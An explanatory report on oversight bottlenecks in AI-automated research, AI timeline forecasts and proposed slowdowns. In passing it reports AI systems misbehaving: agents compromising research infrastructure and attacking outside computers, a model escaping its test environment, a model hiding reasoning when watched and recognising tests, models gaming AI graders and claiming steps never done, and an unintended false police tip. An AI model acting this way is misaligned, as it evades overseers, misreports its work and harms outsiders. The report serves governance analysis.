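In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 code changes contain a serious error. A person needs half an hour to read each change and finds 14 of the 20 errors. An AI reviewer finds 10 of the 20, including 2 of the 6 that the person misses.

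| How the company checks | Hours of human time | Serious errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads everything | 500 | 6 |
| A person reads everything, with tools that halve the time | 250 | 6 |
| An AI and a person both read everything | 500 | 4 |
| An AI reads everything, a person reads a random fifth | 100 | 9 |
| An AI reads everything, no person does | 0 | 10 |
| A person reads a random fifth | 100 | 17 |
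| Nobody checks | 0 | 20 |

The company merges the same 1,000 changes in every row. A manager who looked only at code merged and hours spent would rate the last row as highly as AI review and well above better tools. But the last row lets through more than three times as many errors as careful reading.

#### Better tools

Better tools can save reviewers time without letting more errors through. Software can run tests, summarize a long change and point the reviewer to the riskiest lines. AI agents also leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor the agents continuously, which human employees would not accept. AI may free researchers to do more checking, unless their employer gives them more capabilities work instead.

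This makes checking faster while keeping its purpose, so it shortens the delay without making the result more dangerous. But anyone counting on slow human review to hold back dangerous capabilities would have less time.

#### AI reviewers

An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the result is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer to a human one. It is little evidence for replacing people, because the test didn't measure how many of the bugs that people catch would get past the AI.

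An AI reviewer may share the weaknesses of the AI that wrote the work. In Epoch AI's tests, models preferred their own output to better human work. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi says GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If a model learns to please the reviewer, its approval rate can rise without its work getting better.

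Inc. Russia describes a test at Carnegie Mellon University that shows both the uses and the limits of AI judges. Nine AI systems wrote 135 papers on open scientific problems, and one of the nine, GPT-6 Astra, checked them. It failed 114 for breaches of research integrity, most often because the system that wrote the paper had described steps it never carried out. Human scientists agreed with its assessments of scientific quality in only about two thirds of cases. GPT-6 Astra also found more clean papers among its own than among any other system's.

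#### Sampling

Reading a sample works well if the company chooses the sample by risk. If the riskiest fifth of the changes contained 16 of the 20 errors, 9 errors would get through instead of 17 with the same 100 hours of human reading. Even a random sample helps the company estimate how many errors it is missing.

Sampling is much less effective at catching a single rare error that could do great harm. A person who reads a random fifth of the changes and spots 70% of the errors in them has a 14% chance of finding any particular error.

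#### Less checking

A company can reduce checking without announcing it or even deciding to. Reviewers under pressure approve changes without reading them closely, and the records still show that a person approved each one. Late in the study by He and colleagues, the software company went further and let some changes through after AI review and automatic approval.

With less checking, people also find mistakes later. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, one of several unintended actions Claude took during Anthropic's evaluations and internal use. The tip ended up in spam, but detecting and reporting it took two months, which the police called "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October.

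A delay like that does more harm as agents do more work. At OpenAI's October rate, one researcher's agents complete about 340 workdays' worth in two months, well over a year's work for one person. If an early step contains a hidden flaw, the company may have built all of that work on it.

Relieving a shortage of chips or electricity, for example by building a power plant, speeds up research without changing how carefully the work is checked. Dropping human review also speeds up research, but it makes the resulting system more likely to have a flaw nobody has noticed. People working on safety then have less time and a harder problem.

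### Does competition favor less checking?

Human oversight is arguably a bottleneck because checking slows a project proportionally more as AI speeds up the rest of the work. Suppose a 100-day project includes 10 days of human judgement and 10 days of human checking. Before AI, skipping the checks would have made the project 11% faster. Once AI does the other 80 days of work ten times faster, skipping the checks cuts the project from 28 days to 18, which makes it 56% faster. If AI does that work a hundred times faster, skipping the checks makes the project almost twice as fast.

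A lab that keeps its checks also can't easily tell whether its rivals have kept theirs. If it suspects they haven't, it may fear falling behind, and most of the harm from a bad release would be to people outside the lab. Each lab might then check less than it would like, even if all of them would prefer a rule that kept everyone careful.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked for a similar rule. In September he called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. A mandatory rule would also bind the rivals of a company that wanted to be careful.

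#### Reasons companies might keep checking

Companies have selfish reasons to check some of their work. A bug in a large training run can waste weeks of expensive computing, so a lab that stopped looking for bugs might well move more slowly. Competition therefore gives labs a reason to catch mistakes that would soon hurt them, but much less reason to look for dangers that appear later or hurt outsiders.

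Customers buy less of a bad product, and the weak reception of GPT-6.2 may have reduced OpenAI's sales. This gives companies a reason to fix the faults that users notice, but users can't tell whether anyone read the code behind a training run. A model that behaves well for customers could still have a serious hidden flaw.

Liability gives companies another reason to be careful. If a product hurts someone, a court may ask whether its maker took reasonable care, and a record of skipped reviews would hurt the company's defense. But lawsuits come after the harm, and it can be hard to trace the harm to one missing check. Liability also does the least to deter companies from risking the largest disasters, because they couldn't pay for all the damage.

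Laws can require checks before anything goes wrong, for example by setting a minimum level of human involvement in AI research. This would remove the advantage companies gain by checking less, but only if inspectors could tell real review from approval by someone who hadn't read the work. If the law required only a person's signature, companies would have people sign without reviewing the work.

OpenAI's behavior in the summer of 2026 is some evidence that a leading lab will accept delay. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its monitoring and security. Because the pause followed an incident, it doesn't show that a lab would slow down before one.

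Stricter controls may also slow a lab less than they seem to. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models for this kind of training fell by 59% in a week, but researchers offset about 85% of that drop by using the freed chips for other models. The controls still delayed work on the most dangerous model, which is useful if the danger comes from that one model.

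Competition probably won't eliminate checking, but it is likely to push companies toward the kinds that pay for themselves. Checks against rare or distant dangers need support from law or from people who can see what happens inside the labs.

### What to measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, offers a way to tell whether a company has improved its checking or merely done less of it. The paper defines *oversight* of AI research as the extent to which people understand the research and exercise informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI's work for errors. The *oversight gap* is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

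A company's *oversight capacity*, such as its expert staff and monitoring tools, doesn't guarantee oversight, because the company may decide not to use it. Automation can also widen the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight done, even if people check as much as before. AI produces more work to review, and if it speeds up progress, each decision about the next model may have larger consequences.

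The paper proposes 14 metrics. These bear most directly on oversight:

| Metric | What it could reveal | Effort for the company |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the decisions that matter most | Among the easiest |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people spend more or less time on checking | Among the easiest |
| Lists of what AI systems have permission to do | How much an AI can do before a person steps in | Among the easiest |
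| Incidents in which AI subverts the people in charge | Whether AI systems are evading control | Somewhat more |
| Reviews of how well past oversight worked | How many errors got past the checks | The most |

Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric is enough. They would be especially worried if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while its work also showed more defects. Time records are also ambiguous on their own. People may spend fewer hours checking because their tools have improved or because they are taking less care. Companies can tell which only by reviewing the errors that got through, and that metric takes them the most work.

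Figures on code merged, tasks completed and money spent on agents can all rise when a company checks less, so they can't show whether a rise came from less checking or from something else. The software company that doubled its output hit its target, but its count of merged changes didn't show that almost a third of them had gone in without human review.

Some of these numbers are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide the fact that one leading lab had largely stopped checking while its competitors were still careful.

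## How do forecasters account for bottlenecks?

Forecasts for advanced AI range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Disagreement about chips and power explains some of that gap. But forecasters also date different milestones, and some made their forecasts months before the evidence that changed other people's minds came out.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In December 2025 the group replaced the forecasting model behind it with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model's first milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI that can do all of a developer's programming. The superhuman AI researcher comes later because it also needs *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. *Top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI),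 which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, comes after that.

In this model, compute matters for both training and experiments. The forecasters extrapolate how METR's time horizon grows with effective compute and guess which horizon would mean full automation of coding. Once AI does all the coding, experiment compute becomes the tighter limit, and progress depends mostly on research taste, because a researcher with better taste learns more from each experiment. With the median settings, better taste alone can't sustain an acceleration, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter.

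The new model put the automation of coding about five years later than the old one did:

| Change from the old model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | about 2 years |
| Slower expected growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiment compute counted as an input | about 1 year |
| Other new estimates, mostly about time horizons | about 1 year |

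Scarce inputs therefore account for about two of the five years. The shape of the time-horizon curve had a larger effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, assumed that each doubling of the horizon would come faster than the one before. Assuming a constant doubling time instead moved his date for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034.

Kokotajlo also thought progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two, as reinforcement learning ran out of room to grow. Progress had not slowed by November 2026.

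### The updates of 2026

The forecasting company FutureSearch noted that the forecasters had moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 because new models had kept to the fast trend. He also lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a constant four-month doubling time, that second change alone brings the forecast forward by a little over six months. None of the reasons the forecasters gave involved chips or power.

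The largest revision followed METR's finding that Anthropic was moving at about twice its old pace. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect one in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They also give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

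Their key number is a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. It fits METR's estimates of Anthropic's pace with AI (2x) and without it (about 1.2x). Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of this by November 2026 below 4%. The group then dated the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
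| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up research per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that show a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The February date deserves the least weight because METR's estimate had just contradicted the model, and the date comes from the few simulations that happened to match that estimate. Lifland and colleagues get later dates when they also require the simulations to show an acceleration of only 1.2-fold in May. The other methods are simpler and their results agree fairly well, but they rely on much of the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

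The number is also uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3x. If AI caused 80% of that smaller speed-up, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.2, which would not be very surprising under the old model. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic of intelligence-explosion scenarios who said METR's heavily redacted report "is missing too much".

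Naam finds much shorter time horizons on real work, which also counts against a 2027 date. But his evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not released comparable detail, while the forecasters' evidence comes mainly from Anthropic. Naam and the forecasters could both be right about the companies they looked at, though it would be odd if Anthropic were that different from the other two.

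In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi accepts most of the evidence but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

#### What a shortage would do to the 2027 date

Extending a trend for another year assumes that its causes will continue, including the growth in chips. That is a fair assumption for 2027, because the leading labs can still take chips from other users.

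A proposal to slow AI on purpose gives an idea of how large a compute shortage would have to be to have a similar effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that from January 2027 companies use at most 15% of their compute to make AI more capable. Their example company now uses 64%, so the cap would cut the compute for this work by about three quarters. They roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. No forecast of chip or power supply for 2027 shows a cut close to that size, and in a shortage a lab could protect its research by serving fewer customers.

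Human involvement hardly slows the forecasting model either. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) added a rule that a lab must wait 60 days before using a new AI model for its own research. This delayed superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers kept using the previous model, which was nearly as good. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Neither rule represents people carefully checking everything that AI researchers produce. That might take much longer, but a lab that insisted on it would be slowing down deliberately, which the 2027 forecast excludes.

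### What the panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with strong records of predicting events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It asked about AI that meets these conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
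- It is commercially available.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as equivalent human labor.

Because of the cost condition, scarce chips could delay the milestone even after a lab has an AI that can do all this work, if running it takes too many chips. Scarce chips don't have this effect in the 2027 forecast.

The median expert date is 2050 and the median superforecaster date 2047. Both are conditional on the milestone arriving before 2100, which the median member of each group thinks 80% likely. Experts put a quarter of that conditional probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the plain even-odds date is in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.)

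Strictly, the panelists were predicting when most of the panel would agree that such AI exists, which could be some time after it first exists. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct how it presented earlier questions of this kind in *Introducing LEAP*.

The panel was too cautious about the near future. Its median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Experts also gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and superforecasters by 2028. By November 2026, the best 50% horizon was about 40 hours. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of that, it is already around ten hours. This record is a reason to expect the panel's later dates to move earlier too, although a group that is wrong about a benchmark can still be right about the economy.

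In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study that asked more directly about research automation. Experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. Those odds look low now that METR estimates progress at Anthropic has become twice as fast and would not be surprised if it were three times as fast. But Anthropic is one company, and the whole field may not have sped up as much.

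### The case for long timelines

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that full automation was still decades away. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that an AI that could do a researcher's entire job could also do most other jobs, which is an important step in this kind of argument. Like most professionals, a researcher has to plan, notice mistakes, persuade colleagues and handle situations nobody has described in advance. If that is right, automated research won't arrive years before other automation and speed it up. Labs would have to reach full automation through more chips, more data and more experience of AI in ordinary work, all of which take a long time to build up.

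Epoch AI also expects most of AI's economic value to come from its use throughout the economy, and a smaller part from its use in research. This forecast has held up well so far. OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in combined annualized revenue by selling AI to customers, and no AI has yet taken over a researcher's whole job.

The argument has been less useful for predicting speed. It concerns *full* automation, but Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace with AI that mostly assists people. Partial automation can therefore make the later milestones arrive sooner, even if the last human tasks are very hard to automate.

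Older forecasts based on compute also gave dates that were too late. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra compared the likely growth in compute with several estimates of how much an AI would need to match a human brain. Her median date for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution was around 2050. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which brought the date forward to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Since then, compute and methods have improved faster than Davidson expected. The AI Futures Project reports that, with newer data, his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. A forecaster who now expects chips to hold AI back for decades should explain why the supply of compute won't again grow faster than expected.

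### If the yearly chance falls after 2030

A more moderate view is that an AI breakthrough will probably either come by about 2030 or take much longer. Nobody knows how much effective compute a breakthrough needs. While compute grows quickly, AI passes many of the levels that might be enough each year. If growth slows around 2030, AI will pass fewer of these levels each year, so the yearly chance of a breakthrough will fall.

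Suppose the chance is 20% a year for four years and 5% a year for the next five. The chance that the breakthrough has happened is

- after four years: 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%
- after nine years: 1 − 0.8⁴ × 0.95⁵ = 68%
- after nine years, if the yearly chance never falls: 1 − 0.8⁹ = 87%

The median date for a breakthrough falls in the fourth year with or without the slowdown. If the breakthrough hasn't come by then, the chance of it coming in the next five years is 23% with the slowdown and 67% without it. The slowdown also moves the date by which a breakthrough is 90% likely from about 10 years away to more than 31. Lifland's December 2025 forecast had a similarly long tail, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 but 90% only by 2085, though he had lengthened it partly to allow for mistakes in the model.

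However, a drop in the yearly chance from 20% to 5% is steep. If that chance is proportional to the number of times compute doubles in a year, and progress in methods slows by the same proportion, compute growth would have to fall from fourfold to about 1.4-fold a year. That would require spending on chips to stay flat for several years. With growth of 1.9-fold, the rate suggested by the electricity forecasts, the yearly chance would be about 10%, and the total chance after nine years would be 76%.

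The argument also leaves out AI's own contribution to research. If AI systems keep getting better at research, the yearly chance could rise even while compute growth slows. The AI Futures Project expects this in its faster simulations.

### Where the disagreements come from

The forecasts differ in more than their dates:

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Compute | Research automation and human involvement |
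|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Growth slows, and experiments compete for chips | AI speeds up research gradually |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No shortage soon enough to matter | AI replaces human researchers, with no deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI that beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical work | Medians of 2050 and 2047, if before 2100 | Left to each panelist, but running costs are capped | Left to each panelist |
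| Cotra, 2020 | AI with the impact of the Industrial Revolution | Around 2050 | Sets the date | No speed-up from AI-run research |

The forecasts use different milestones, but that explains only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. TED-AI is the closest match to the panel's milestone. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of its own milestone by 2039. The panel's conditions on price, sale and general agreement might add a few years, but not twenty.

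The survey date explains a few more years at most. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. If the panelists had also moved their forecasts three years earlier, their medians would still be in the mid-to-late 2040s.

So research automation is probably the largest source of disagreement. The 2027 forecast depends on AI soon taking over research and then quickly improving at everything else. Most panelists evidently don't expect this, though it's unclear from their medians why. Some may think AI lacks abilities that more research won't soon supply, and others may expect companies to take decades to put AI to use.

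Bottlenecks matter more to the forecasts of people who already expect AI to transform research fairly soon. In the December 2025 model, they delayed the forecast by about two years. They cause almost no delay for anyone who expects the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because the slowdown in compute comes too late to affect that date.

This division is imperfect, since a bottleneck may be the reason a person doubts research automation. Someone who thinks AI researchers will run out of chips for their experiments will expect little from automating research, and will give a late date even if the chip supply keeps growing as fast as it does now.

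## How much time does this leave for alignment and governance?

Most of the laws and agreements that might govern advanced AI are at least a year from taking effect. By then, AI could complete tasks several times as long as those it can complete today. A shortage of chips or electricity would give people working on safety more time only if it slowed AI before AI gained dangerous capabilities.

### The dates of current laws and talks

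The European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Separate EU rules cover the most capable general-purpose models. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for global standards (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). But no country has to meet that deadline, and governments would still have to put an agreed framework into practice.

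The table shows how much AI's time horizon would grow between early December 2026 and the end of each process, at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and at the older one of seven:

| Process | Finished by | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another investigation like METR's at Anthropic | 11 weeks from now | 1.6x | 1.3x |
| UN framework, if countries meet the target | November 2027 | 9x | 3x |
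| First EU duties for high-risk systems | December 2027 | 10x | 3x |
| Second EU duties for high-risk systems | August 2028 | 46x | 7x |
| End of the new US Congress | January 2029 | 120x | 12x |

At the faster rate, AI would go from 40-hour tasks to tasks that fill most of a working year by August 2028. That rate may not last, but even at the slower one, AI would be several times more capable on this measure by the time the rules legislators are now writing take effect.

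In the United States, the proposed limits are still bills and outlines. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would let the government shut systems down in an emergency. It would also permanently stop states from making their own rules in this area. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill doesn't require companies to reduce catastrophic risk below any set level.

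The November elections improved the chances of a federal AI law. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures could still pass, such as protection for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reports and better security for model weights. Congress could also attach AI rules to bills it has to pass each year.

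### What a delay is worth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used it to improve alignment. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees, arguing in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that getting the risk very low would take many years, because nobody is within a year or two of confidently knowing how to align superintelligent AI.

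This disagreement matters more than the exact date of a chip shortage. If Amodei is right, a shortage that delayed dangerous systems by 18 months could make a large difference. If Lifland is right, the delay would mainly give governments more time to negotiate a longer slowdown.

Nobody can tell from past progress whether a slowdown would leave enough time to solve alignment, since researchers don't know how much of the problem remains. But delay probably has some value even if the time is too short. During a delay, evaluators can finish tests, companies can secure their models, and legislators can pass rules that don't depend on solving alignment.

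#### When the delay comes

Some safety research needs capable models. Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show such behavior, so researchers can learn much more from them.

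If he is right, an extra year shortly before AI becomes dangerous is more useful than one gained much earlier. This applies less to law and diplomacy, because governments could have used extra time in 2023 to hire experts and agree on how to inspect data centers, regardless of what the models could do then.

#### Who loses the chips

A chip shortage also takes compute away from safety researchers, which hurts some kinds of work more than others. Writing a law or securing a building needs hardly any AI chips, but testing a new way to train models to be honest may need many. AI systems that monitor other AI systems also run on chips, which a company could otherwise rent to customers.

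In an ordinary compute shortage, an AI company has fewer chips for everything, and it may cut safety work first because that work brings in no revenue. A deliberate limit can avoid this problem. Larsen and Dean propose capping work that makes AI more capable, which would free about half of their example company's compute for safety research or for customers.

#### Whether anyone uses it

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how a company can gain time without resolving the doubts that made it pause. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) recounts that OpenAI found Astra was extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. The testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it somebody was reading.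 They told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

The pause produced information, and OpenAI tightened its security. But extra weeks help less if a company has already decided to release the model regardless of the test results.

AI may speed up medical research, so delaying it could also mean that some cures arrive too late for people they would have helped. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. The case for delay therefore depends on whether it improves safety enough to outweigh those losses.

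### Can AI speed up safety research as much?

If AI sped up safety research and capability research by the same factor, rapid progress would be less worrying. Dangerous systems would arrive sooner, but safety researchers would get more done each year.

Alignment researchers do much of the same work as other AI researchers, such as writing code, training models and analyzing results, so coding agents should help them with those steps about as much as they help anyone. AI can also read far more logs than people can and search a company's software for security holes. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

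However, AI improves fastest at tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers can measure whether a change makes a model better at programming, but they have no similar way to measure whether the model would behave well once it had real power. Astra's behavior makes this harder to measure, since a model that recognizes a test may pass it without being safe. An AI with hidden flaws could also produce flawed safety research, so people would need to check that research especially carefully.

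Under Amdahl's law, AI speeds up research much less when people must do a larger share of it. Suppose people must do 20% of capability research and 50% of safety research, and AI does the rest ten times faster. Capability research then runs 3.6 times as fast and safety research only 1.8 times. If the two had kept pace before, safety research would now fall behind unless the company doubled the resources it gave to safety.

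Those two shares are invented, and nobody has published a good measurement of the real ones. METR's study at Anthropic estimated how much AI speeds up gains in capability, not in safety. AI probably speeds up safety research less, because so much of that research depends on judgement. But companies can partly make up for this by moving people and chips to safety research. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) says Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

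### Would the lost progress come back in a jump?

Critics of slowing down argue that it makes later progress faster. If a lab stops training large models but keeps buying chips, it can train a much larger model as soon as the pause ends. People would then have to deal with a sudden leap in capability instead of several smaller steps.

In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a lab whose compute grows fourfold a year lengthens the time horizon of its AI 3.4-fold in a normal year. If the lab stops all training and experiments for one year but keeps buying chips at the old rate, it can put four times as much compute into a training run when it resumes. That alone lengthens the time horizon 1.9-fold, so the lab recovers about half of the lost year's progress at once. It can also run more experiments than before, which helps it recover part of the rest.

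Pausing training for a year while changing nothing else might delay AI by well under a year, and capabilities would jump when training resumed. That is a serious objection to such a pause.

It applies much less to a chip shortage, because chips that were never made can't be stockpiled. New memory factories also take time to reach full output, so supply would recover over many months. The main thing that could build up is more efficient methods, because researchers who are short of chips look for ways to use fewer of them. Those savings would make the next large supply of chips go further.

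A deliberate slowdown can also avoid a jump. Governments could raise a limit on training compute in small steps, or a company could give its new chips to customers and safety researchers until it was ready to use them for training. Even after a badly designed pause, the lab only returns to roughly where it would have been without the pause, so safety workers have still had the extra months. But they lose the chance to watch the intermediate models and learn from their failures.

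### Slowing down on purpose

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow the automation of AI research if necessary. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, gives the full text, which says the tools to do this across all companies do not exist yet. The letter asked governments to develop them but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

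#### Amodei's two essays

By September, Amodei wanted the slowdown itself. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that within 6–12 months, similar but more capable agents could take control of computers across the internet.

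Amodei proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within two days, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Trump, however, called fear of AI a "hoax".

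On November 30, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a general power to slow the most advanced development. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build later ones. He still rejects a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

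He also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wants to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

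#### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay has little effect because staff can still run experiments, improve existing models and develop methods for the next one. The run will benefit from what they learn when it starts in January. The main loss is the extra help that the new model would have given researchers if it had been ready six weeks earlier.

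A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Each time, researchers have to work with a weaker assistant for longer, so the next model also arrives later. Lifland gives these median delays, assuming that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements:

| Measure | Delay of the superhuman AI researcher | Delay of TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
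| 60–90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These medians have wide ranges and come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which had given Anthropic's recent acceleration a very low probability. The comparison between measures is therefore probably more reliable than the exact number of days. None of the measures comes close to the year or two that Amodei wants.

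A thief who copied the model's weights could use the model without any of Anthropic's safeguards. If six weeks of security work prevents such a theft, that may matter far more than a three-day delay.

#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026 (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). A model had escaped its test environment and reached the internet, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company had also moved resources toward safety during its August pause.

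An 11-day pause is brief, but it shows that a leading developer can stop its most important work at short notice. Both pauses followed incidents, but Anthropic says no incident or suspected incident prompted its delay.

OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards. On November 30 it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and the limits could rise as monitoring improved. The length of the delay would then depend on how quickly safety work succeeded instead of on a fixed number of days.

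#### Can anyone check?

Outsiders cannot confirm that Anthropic delayed anything. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors in October as a business risk. The blogger believes that something was postponed, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because it exempts safety research and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

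Evaluators embedded in AI companies could solve much of this problem by watching the work. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have so far not let them see everything an employee can, partly to protect trade secrets.

#### How much of a lead the US can spend

American companies can slow down alone only until Chinese companies catch up. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6–12 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at 6 or 7 months, but estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American progress slows, Chinese developers will have less to copy and may slow down too.

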